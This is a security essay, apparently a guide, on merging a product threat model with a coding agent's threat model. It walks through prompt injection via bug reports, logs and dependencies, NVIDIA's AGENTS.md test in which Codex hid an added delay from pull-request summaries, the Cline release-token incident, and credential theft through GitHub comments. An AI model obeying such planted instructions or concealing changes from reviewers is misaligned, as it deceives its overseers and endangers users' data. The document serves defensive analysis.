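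This attack takes much more work than a bug report. Against those two models, each attack needed over 4,000 trial queries on average, and the attacker has to predict which code the assistant will read. But a filter that searches for hidden instructions would find nothing, because a variable name is neither an instruction nor a false statement.

An attacker who can already edit the code still has a reason to introduce the flaw indirectly. If he wrote it himself, a reviewer might catch it and would know whose it was. The renaming looks like tidying, and the vulnerable query appears later under a colleague's name.

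### A package the attacker chose

The man who filed the bug report needs only a one-line edit that adds his package to the list of software the shop's application uses. That line is a source threat, because the shop's developers never intended it, and the package is a dependency threat.

SLSA's defence against dependency threats is to check a package's provenance, a record of where the package came from and how its producer built it. An attacker who publishes his own package has no reason to forge this record. He can build the package from his own source code on a reputable service, and the record will correctly show that it is his. SLSA says its controls can't directly stop a producer who intends harm. The people who use the package need some other reason to trust him, such as a large number of active users or a reputation he wouldn't want to lose.

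A developer who chooses a package can consider these things, though many don't, while an agent that took the name from a bug report may have considered none of them. The shop's list of approved packages is useful because each name on it should mean that a person once decided to trust the producer.

Each of the shop's packages has its own suppliers and dependencies, with the same three kinds of threat. A company that has never used a coding agent can therefore be harmed by an attack on one, if the maintainers of a package its software indirectly depends on let an agent read their public bug reports.

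### A package that gives the agent orders

A malicious package can also attack the agent. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from NVIDIA, describes how the company's red team tested OpenAI's Codex. The team wrote a small program that prints "Hello, World!" and depends on a library the team also wrote. In this scenario, the developer asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

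Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access. When Codex built the program, the library's code ran, as any dependency's code can. The library first checked whether it was running inside Codex, so that it would do nothing unusual on an ordinary developer's machine. It then wrote a rule file called AGENTS.md.

The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay at the start of the program and to keep this out of the pull request's title and description. Codex added the delay and, also on the file's instructions, a code comment asking any AI system that summarised the pull request not to mention the delay. The attack thus passed from the library to the rule file, then to the agent, and then into the product's source code.

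The simulated attack was conspicuous. The file also contained an instruction for Codex to drop the developer's own request, and a developer who saw that the greeting hadn't changed would probably have looked more closely. A real attacker could leave out that instruction and choose something less noticeable than a five-minute delay.

According to NVIDIA, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency. NVIDIA agrees that the attacker must already have a malicious library running its code in the project. One way to test OpenAI's conclusion is to consider what that attacker could do without the agent.

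| The attacker wants to | With the library alone | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Run code where the program is built | Possible | Nothing |
| Run code in the finished product | Possible if the product includes the library | A way in for libraries that developers use only for building or testing |
| Change the project's own source code | The library can overwrite files, but somebody has to submit the change | The agent fits the change to the code and submits it with work that the developer requested |
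| Keep the change after the developers remove the library | Difficult, unless the attacker has already gained access elsewhere | The change stays in the source code until somebody finds it |

OpenAI's conclusion is right for a library that ships with the product, because such a library could delay the program itself, or do much worse, without Codex's help.

That argument is less convincing for a library that developers use only to run tests. Without an agent, a careful company could confine the library to an isolated machine with no passwords or internet access, where it could do little harm. NVIDIA's library had no internet access either. But the agent's pull request is supposed to leave the isolated environment, so the attacker's change can leave with it and end up on the company's servers. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the project in advance. The instruction applied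 to any program in the same language, and Codex worked out where to put the delay.

The reply is still right that this attack can't be more likely than a malicious library in the project, so the shop doesn't need a new estimate of how often such libraries appear. But it does need to add to its existing entry for malicious packages that deleting the package may no longer undo the damage.

NVIDIA recommends fixing each dependency to an exact version and watching for unexpected changes to AGENTS.md. The sandbox rule in its other guidance, which blocks writes to the agent's configuration files, would also help if the operating system enforced it for every program, because a rule that restricted only the agent's own editing tool would not stop the library from changing those files.

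### Stolen release credentials

An attacker who can publish software in a company's name doesn't need to change its source code. Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, had such an incident in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's first-hand account, and *Clinejection* gives that of Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), the security researcher who found the underlying flaw.

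In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report, and the harness put the report's title straight into the prompt. The agent could run commands. Khan tested an attack on a copy of the project, using the title to tell the agent to install a software package first. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, installed it in every attempt, and the package's code ran immediately.

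This agent appeared to have little authority because it could read the repository but not change it. But its machine shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to save time, with the job that published Cline's releases each night. An attacker who could run commands through the agent could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then load them while it had access to the publishing credentials. Khan also found that those credentials could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly test versions.

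Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several times to reach Cline, without success, before publishing his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public package registry through which it distributes its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised release, which stayed up for about eight hours.

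The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and a script that installed the OpenClaw agent. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate and says that installing it posed no security risk. That somewhat understates the risk, given the weaknesses that Deng and colleagues found in OpenClaw, but the attacker could have installed something more harmful.

Neither account proves that the attacker got the token through the bug-sorting agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache around the start of February and considers the agent the most obvious way in, but he writes that this is unclear. He only presumes that the person who published the release had used the flaw. Software Mansion's summary, which traces the attack from a bug report to a malicious package, is therefore more definite than the evidence supports.

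Even so, the flaw shows how an agent can affect a release without having permission to change it. A team that filled in "Authority held while reading" from the agent's GitHub permissions would have written "read the code, edit bug reports". They would have left out the cache, because nobody had given the agent permission to alter releases. Rizwan compares the arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access", which means letting them all run commands on the company's machine.

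Most of the remaining steps were ordinary. SLSA already lists cache poisoning as a build threat and recommends isolating caches from one another. Cline says that nobody tampered with its source repository, so reading all of it would not have revealed the problem with the release. Reading the source code would not have revealed Thompson's compiler backdoor either.

Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and now attaches a signed record to each release, linking the release to a particular build and source version. The record makes a release from a stolen token easier to spot, because the thief can't produce a matching one. It gives less protection against an attacker who gets into the official build, since that build would sign the attacker's work too, so the change to the caches is at least as important.

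In April 2026 researchers demonstrated a more direct theft, called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Aonan Guan discovered the method with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and that they confirmed it worked on three agents that run on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. Guan's post, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), explains that an outsider puts the attack in the text of a pull request or bug report. The agent reads the text as part of its task and leaks the project's access tokens and keys through GitHub. A rule that blocks connections to unknown websites may not prevent this, because the agent needs access to GitHub to do its work.

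The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. In live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, most models resisted text in such descriptions. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that all three companies paid the researchers a reward, but none published a warning or registered the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Guan told her he was certain that some users were still pinned to a vulnerable version. Pinning protects a team from an unexpected bad update, but it also blocks the fix, and a team that hasn't heard of the flaw has no reason to change the pin.

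### From the product back to the agent

The shop's application stores what strangers type, and the agent may read it weeks later. This text includes bug reports, delivery notes, product reviews and messages to the support staff. Przymus and colleagues mention that attackers have used specially written tickets in Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work and requests, to trigger actions by an AI system at Atlassian.

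Logs are a less obvious way to attack the agent because the application writes them, but they often quote its users. Suppose an attacker types a message for the agent into the name field of a login form. A parameterised query keeps the message out of the database command, and the application refuses the login and logs the failed attempt, including the name entered. Every defence in the product has worked. But when a developer asks the agent a week later why so many logins are failing, the agent opens the log and reads the message, which it may treat as an instruction.

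She didn't need an account to do this. Under "Who can write to it", the shop's row for bug reports lists any customer with an account, but a row for the login log would have to list anyone on the internet. A log may also suit her better than a static file, as it did in Fu and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4-mini.

The application may well clean the text before storing it, but the cleaning is designed for a particular kind of program that will read it. It can neutralise characters that a database or browser would treat as commands, and remove line breaks so that nobody can forge a second log entry. These steps leave English sentences intact, including any written as instructions to an agent.

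A simple precaution is to log less. If the application recorded only the time, the type of failure and a customer number if there is one, the woman's message would never reach the agent. As with the fixed-value form for bug reports, the drawback is that the agent may lack information it needs, because the exact text a customer typed sometimes causes the fault. When the agent needs that text, the shop can have it read the log without permission to edit the code.

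Some of what the agent reads comes from the product's suppliers rather than its customers. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that just asking a coding agent to review a third-party library could let an attacker run code on the reviewer's machine, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports.

An attacker who has already got something into the product is in a much stronger position. Suppose one of the man's reports works and his package runs on the shop's server, where it can produce error messages. When the agent investigates them, the man has much of the power of the attacker in Fu and colleagues' main experiment, who controlled a running service and nearly always succeeded. He might have needed a hundred reports for his first success, but the next could take only one or two error messages.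 The shop's formula for repeated attempts doesn't account for this.

The package may also be hard to get rid of. If a developer deletes it but leaves its error messages in the log, the agent may read there that the application needs the package and add it again. Thompson's compiler similarly restored his backdoor whenever somebody compiled a clean copy of the source. The agent is less reliable than the compiler, since it might ignore the message, and anyone who thinks to look in the log can find the message. After removing a malicious package, the shop should therefore have a person check the logs and saved notes from when the package was running before the agent can read them.

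## How are the two threat models combined?

The bug report attack starts in the product, passes through the agent and ends back in the product. A product threat model covers the two ends of this path and an agent threat model covers the middle, so a team that keeps the two models separate may never document the whole path. Two papers from November 2026 locate the problem in the connections between parts of the system. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of programming with AI tools, argues that security depends on preserving the trust assumptions between components as well as on protecting each component. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* treats security as depending on the architecture and how permissions combine, rather than on how an individual agent behaves.

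The shop can combine its two threat models in six steps:

1. Draw both diagrams.
2. Mark every flow that crosses between them, in both directions.
3. For each crossing, write down what the receiving side assumes and what the sending side guarantees. List the assumptions that nobody guarantees.
4. In the product threat model, add an attacker who holds the agent's write access.
5. In the agent threat model, treat every product field that an outsider can write as a hostile channel.
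6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no new path appears.

### Finding the crossings

The product's diagram contains the customer, the web application, the customer database and the issue tracker. The agent's diagram contains the harness, the language model, the repository, the test runner and the deployment pipeline. The pipeline could go in either diagram, as long as one team takes responsibility for it. Only two of the 14 flows between these elements cross from one diagram to the other. Bug reports go from the tracker to the harness, and finished code goes from the pipeline to the web application.

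Two crossings are too few, because a diagram shows only the flows that somebody thought of. To find the others, the shop's developers can take each element on one side and ask whether anything on the other side reads it, runs it or copies from it. This check adds three crossings. The agent reads the application's log when a developer asks about failed logins. The test runner runs the packages that the product depends on. The agent also posts replies in the tracker, and the web application shows them to customers.

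Sometimes a person passes data from the system to the agent. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) lists pasted tickets among an attacker's ways into a coding agent, along with poisoned issue descriptions and repository files. If a developer copies an attacker's bug report into the prompt, the harness labels the text as the developer's own request, which gives the language model more reason to obey it.

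### Assumptions that nobody guarantees

Engineers who verify large systems piece by piece use assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each component a contract with an assumption about what its surroundings will supply and a guarantee about what the component will do if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) writes a contract as C = (V, A, G), where V is the set of variables that describe the component, A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. In its example, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that an agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The guarantee does not apply if the policy service provides false information.

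Two components fit together when the guarantee of the first is strong enough to establish the assumption of the second:

G₁ ⇒ A₂

The same test works for threat models, although their assumptions are written in ordinary language and nobody can prove the implication formally. The table applies the test to the shop's five crossings.

| Crossing | The receiving side assumes | The sending side guarantees | Nobody guarantees |
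|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports (product to agent) | A report describes a fault and does nothing else | A logged-in customer sent it; it has a normal length and contains no browser script | The text won't steer the agent |
| Application log (product to agent) | The log contains the application's own words | Each entry takes up one line and can't act as a database command | No entry quotes a stranger |
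| Packages in test runs (product to agent) | Running the tests changes nothing else | Every package is on the approved list | A package leaves the agent's instruction file alone |
| Merged code (agent to product) | A developer intended every change | The tests passed and somebody approved the pull request | The reviewer understood the change, and the pipeline built the version the reviewer saw |
| Replies in the tracker (agent to product) | A member of staff wrote the reply | The agent has permission to reply | The reply contains no private data and no harmful link |

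The guarantees in the third column are true and useful, but most of them were made for a different purpose. For example, the framework by Siu and colleagues could count the man who files a bug report as an authenticated source, because he is logged in to the shop's website. That login entitles him to file reports and see his own orders, but not to direct the agent. If the harness received his report labelled only "authenticated", the label would be accurate, but the agent could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

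Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, call this kind of failure a security-context discontinuity, meaning that a fact needed to justify an action gets lost, weakened or reinterpreted between two controls. In their payment example, a policy check approves a transfer to a merchant who appears under a short name. Another program, the adapter, then replaces the short name with a bank account number. An attacker who has taken over the adapter can insert their own account number and sign the result. The signature is valid, the operation is still a permitted transfer, and a permit issued at this point will cover the wrong account. No check confirms that the account number belongs to the merchant the policy approved.

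The shop has a similar weakness in its merged code. A developer approves a pull request, the agent adds another edit, and the pipeline builds the result. The review and the build both work, but on different versions of the code. The shop can prevent this by having the pipeline reject any version that differs from the approved one.

Zheng and Yang compared their own system with partial combinations of controls on 2,560 simulated attacks. The best partial combination let a harmful action through in 65.6% of the attacks, and the full system let none through. Zheng and Yang founded the company that published the system, and they built each attack to break a particular check, so the percentages don't estimate how often real systems fail. But the results do show that several working controls can still leave a gap when combined.

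The row for merged code also shows what happens when two teams write their threat models separately. Suppose the team that runs the agent follows NVIDIA's sandbox guidance, which expressly excludes manipulated output, and the product team finished its threat model before the agent arrived, assuming that the shop's own developers write the code. Both documents are sensible, but neither covers the one thing the man needs for his attack, which is for the agent to write harmful code inside the project folder.

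NVIDIA's exclusion is reasonable because a sandbox cannot judge whether code is harmful, so that guarantee has to come from somewhere else. Formal proofs have the same limit. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that a monitor can keep an agent within a contract however the language model behaves, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor. The proof covers which actions the agent takes, but not the content of permitted actions. Such a monitor could establish that the agent edited only files it may edit, but not what the edits do.

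Each entry in the last column of the table therefore needs an owner. For assumptions that remain after all the proofs, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests asking which ones the parties accept, who takes responsibility for them, and what happens if they fail. At the shop, the head of development might accept the risk that a reviewer misunderstands a change, and the person who runs the website might take responsibility for the replies in the tracker. If nobody will take responsibility for an assumption, the team needs to fix that.

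It helps when the designers of a control state their assumptions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system in which every command that a coding agent proposes needs approval before its effects become permanent. The threat model assumes that the approver, the mechanism that undoes a command's effects, and the boundary of the agent's container can all be trusted. A team that adopts such a system can copy these three assumptions into its own table and look for whoever guarantees each one. Trust in the approver will probably be the hardest to justify.

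### An attacker with the agent's write access

Most product threat models include customers, strangers and perhaps a dishonest employee. Step 4 adds an attacker who can make any change the agent can make, however they gained control. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) combines STRIDE with two catalogues of threats to AI. It similarly assumes an attacker with full access to the code that a coding agent creates, whether through deception, an insider or a software flaw.

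The threat model should assume that the attacker can do whatever the agent can actually do, which may be more than its assigned task suggests. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) notes that coding agents run with privileges delegated by a user or a pipeline, and can change processes and configurations as well as files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies compare a compromised agent to an insider, because it can use its legitimate access while appearing to work normally.

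This attacker has the agent's write access, and so can weaken any defence that is code in the repository, including the limit on login attempts, the parameterised query and the check on who may read an order. The attacker can also alter the test that would have detected the change. The defences that still work are outside the repository. For instance, the shop can restrict what the web application's account may read in the customer database and stop the web server from connecting to unknown addresses.

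The restriction on the web server, for example, comes from combining the two threat models. It would make it much harder for a malicious package to send the customer data to the man. Neither model included it on its own, because the agent's controls were all on the machine where the agent runs, and the product team had no reason to distrust its own code.

Step 5 works in the other direction. The product team lists every field that an outsider can fill in: the bug report form, the name on the login form, delivery notes, product reviews, and the text a browser sends to identify itself, which web servers commonly log. The agent's team then marks the fields that the agent can read, directly or through a log. Each marked field gets its own row in the agent threat model, recording who can fill in the field and what authority the agent has while reading it. Many fields can be ruled out quickly.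 For example, product reviews need no row unless the agent starts reading them.

### Repeating until nothing new appears

Each of these steps can create work for the other. For example, an attacker who can change the web application can also write whole error messages into the log that the agent reads, and those messages may lead to further changes in the application.

The repetition has a simple mathematical form. Let R₀ be the set of things that an attacker can influence at the start. Each round adds whatever those things can influence in turn:

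Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {everything that something in Rₖ can change}

The analysis stops when a round adds no new elements. It always stops, because the diagram has a finite number of elements and every earlier round must have added at least one. Here is the result for the woman at the login form, who has no account with the shop.

| Round | What she can newly influence |
|---|---|
| Start | The name field in the login log |
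| 1 | The agent's context window |
| 2 | The repository, the test runner and the agent's replies in the tracker |
| 3 | The deployment pipeline and the web application |
| 4 | The customer database and the rest of the log |
| 5 | Nothing |

An attacker who can do nothing but submit failed logins reaches the customer database in four rounds. An analyst using only the product threat model would have stopped at the start, after concluding that the application stored the attacker's text safely, while one using only the agent threat model might never have listed her as an attacker.

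This method ignores likelihood and assumes that every control fails, so it exaggerates what an attacker can do. It can also miss paths, because it follows only the connections on the diagram. Cline's developers could have repeated these steps many times without finding the cache that their bug-sorting agent shared with the release job if nobody had drawn it on the diagram. A team that has just found a surprising path should therefore look for elements missing from the diagram before it starts another round.

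### Putting numbers on one path

To find out which paths deserve attention first, the shop can turn them into an attack tree. Schneier (1999) introduced the term in *Attack Trees* for a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. Amenaza's *A Step by Step Guide to Attack Tree-based Risk Analysis* distinguishes OR nodes, AND nodes and leaves. The attacker achieves an OR node by achieving any one of the items under it, and an AND node by achieving all of them. A leaf is a step the analyst doesn't break down further. In a patent filed in 1996, Schneier explains that the values on the nodes can be a yes or no, a cost, a time or a probability. He also proposes using the trees to list a system's security assumptions and to evaluate changes to the system.

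Here is a small part of the shop's tree. The percentages are invented for illustration.

- Read the customers' data (OR)
  - Break in through the login form
  - Get a harmful change into the application (AND)
    - A report steers the agent: 2%
    - The change passes review: 10%
    - The pipeline ships the change: 90%

For an AND node, the analyst multiplies the probabilities:

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0018

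One report therefore has a 0.18% chance of success. But by the formula for repeated attempts, 500 independent reports give the man about a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful change into the application. To bring that chance below 5%, the shop would have to limit him to 28 reports, or find a reviewer who misses only about one harmful change in 180 instead of one in ten.

The first of the three numbers comes from trials with poisoned reports. To measure the second, the shop has to plant harmful changes in pull requests and count how many the reviewer catches. The third comes from the pipeline's history. Nobody measures the second number if the agent's team stops its analysis when the agent opens a pull request and the product team starts its own once the code has been merged.

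Multiplying the numbers doesn't require the three steps to be independent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, combine successive safeguards by the chain rule of probability, in which each factor depends on what happened before it. For the man's attack, the rule is

P = P(steered) × P(passes, given steered) × P(ships, given steered and passed)

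The 10% in the middle factor has to be the reviewer's failure rate on changes that came from a successful hostile report, which may be quite different from the failure rate on harmful changes in general.

### A reviewer that reads the same report

Suppose the shop has a second agent review the pull request, and gives it the original bug report so that it can judge whether the change fixes the fault. The man wrote that report to persuade an agent that a harmful change is necessary, and if the pull request contains such a change, the report has already persuaded the first agent. The second agent reads the same argument and may well accept it too.

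If the reviewer now passes 60% of these changes instead of 10%, again an invented figure, the chance of success per report becomes

0.02 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.0108

Over 500 independent attempts, the total exceeds 99%. The shop's own tests might miss the problem. If the shop planted harmful changes without the reports that argue for them, the second agent might catch 90%, and the shop would enter a 10% miss rate in the tree with some confidence.

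Tests by Isbarov and colleagues provide evidence that what a reviewer reads can have this effect. An instruction file in the pull request was enough to keep Claude from reporting a flaw. This was one attack on one kind of reviewer, so it supports the direction of the effect but not the 60% figure.

Bensalem and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which several safeguards rely on the same language model, so one weakness in the model defeats them all. They call the effect on their safety estimates pessimistic, meaning that the system is safer than a calculation that assumes the safeguards fail independently would suggest. This seems to contradict the shop's result because they are asking a different question. Suppose two barriers each fail 10% of the time.

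| | At least one barrier fails | Both barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 19% | 1% |
| The barriers always fail together | 10% | 10% |

Bensalem and colleagues count a system as safe only if every safeguard holds, so fewer cases are unsafe when failures coincide. But the man has to get past every barrier, so the last column applies to him. In that column, the shared failure makes him ten times as likely to succeed.

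Using a different language model for the reviewer helps somewhat, but Bensalem and colleagues caution that leading models share much of their training data, and that the safeguards in their design all process the same plan. Changing what the reviewer reads is probably more effective. The shop could show the reviewer only the code change and have it describe what the change does before anyone compares that description with the report. The man's words could still reach the reviewer if the first agent copies them into a code comment, so the shop should remove the comments from the reviewer's copy.

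The six agencies recommend redundant agents that validate each other's outputs and a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. Whether this helps depends on what the checking agents read. A human reviewer who reads the same input as the agent can also be misled. The developer who looked at the hostile reports by Przymus and colleagues found them plausible at first glance. But a person can get information the attacker didn't write by telephoning the customer, trying the checkout page on a phone, or asking a colleague about the package.

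### Would one large threat model be simpler?

Much of this work is needed only because there are two threat models. The shop could instead draw everything on a single diagram, and its 14 original flows fit easily on one page. A single model would remove the risk of a threat being left out of both documents, and it would follow the agencies' advice to handle AI security within the established frameworks.

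For a small shop where the same few people maintain the website and the agent, a single threat model is probably the better choice. The developers would still need steps 3 to 5, because STRIDE per element examines each element or flow separately. Applying it to the shop's diagram produces 83 questions, but none covers how much protection the parameterised query gives once an attacker can edit the repository, or whether two reviewers have read the same text.

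A larger company has reasons to keep the two threat models separate. One team may run a coding agent that fifty product teams use, and each product team would gain little by analysing the harness again. David and colleagues face the same choice with their formal contracts. They accept that one large contract is possible but prefer several smaller ones, because each can have its own owner, be changed without affecting the others, and be reused and audited more easily. They argue from engineering experience and don't test these arguments on threat models.

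The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by practitioners, lists "Perfect Representation" among the habits that hinder threat modeling. It advises making several representations, because no single view is ideal and another may reveal different problems. The same list warns against losing sight of the big picture, since parts of a model may depend on one another. So the manifesto supports having two models only if someone is responsible for the connections between them. In practice, one named person should own the table of crossings, however the company divides the rest.

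The system-theoretic methods that the agencies recommend are another way to examine the whole system. Analysts use System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec, to look for dangers in a design or a running system. They use a companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), to investigate incidents.

An analyst using STPA begins with the losses the owners want to avoid, then draws who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks how it could contribute to a loss. A controller might fail to take the action, take it when it shouldn't, take it too early or too late, or stop it at the wrong moment.

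One control action at the shop is approving a pull request. The obvious danger is that a reviewer approves a harmful one, and the analyst has to explain why a sensible reviewer would do so. Part of the explanation is that the reviewer relies for feedback on the agent's description of the change, which the agent based on the man's report. The analyst can thus use STPA to find this shared input without probabilities, which is useful when the shop has no data for its attack tree.

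The agencies don't compare STPA with other methods, so their guidance contains no evidence that it finds more threats to agents than a careful analysis of the crossings would. A full STPA also takes a lot of time, so the shop could start with the few control actions that determine what passes from the agent to the product: approving a change, merging it, deploying it, and adding a package to the approved list.

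### When to redo the analysis

Leath and Huang consider "threat model drift" the main difficulty in practice. After a team's thorough first assessment, different developers give the agent a new tool, rewrite its standing instructions, or connect a plugin or a new kind of memory. Each change alters what the agent can do or whose input it acts on, so the threat model is soon out of date. The table shows how much of the assessment each kind of change requires.

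| Change | Example at the shop | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The agent can now query the customer database | All six steps, starting with the diagrams |
| New data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | The crossings and their assumptions, with a new row for the channel |
| Wider permission | The agent may merge its own changes when the tests pass | The attacker with the agent's write access, and the attack tree |
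| New language model | The supplier replaces the model | The trials behind the numbers |

Giving the agent wider permissions can invalidate the analysis without adding anything to the diagram. If the agent may merge its own changes, the review step disappears from the attack tree. With the same invented numbers, the chance of success per report rises from 0.18% to 1.8%, and the man would need only about 40 independent reports for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

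When only the language model changes, the crossings and their assumptions stay the same. Bensalem and colleagues note that the structure of their contracts carries over to a new model, but its operators have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. The agencies similarly recommend evaluating agents when their tools, models or access to resources change. A new model needs this evaluation even when it does better on public tests.

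Changes to the product are easier to miss. Suppose the shop lets customers add a gift message to an order, and the application logs the message whenever a delivery fails. Any customer can now write text that reaches the agent through the logs, but the product team sees a harmless text field and has no reason to mention it to the people who run the agent. A new field that outsiders can fill in should therefore trigger a review of the agent, even if the agent hasn't changed.

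Software can catch some of these changes. Leath and Huang built a scanner that can report only the threats a pull request adds to the existing code, and block the merge if they are serious. They say that teams using it start to think about security earlier, but they give no figures. The scanner reads code, so it won't detect when someone widens a permission in GitHub's settings or when a supplier replaces a model. The file that makes GitHub run the scan is also in the repository. Unless the shop protects this file as it protects the agent's instruction file, a misled agent could switch off the scan in the same pull request that introduces a threat.
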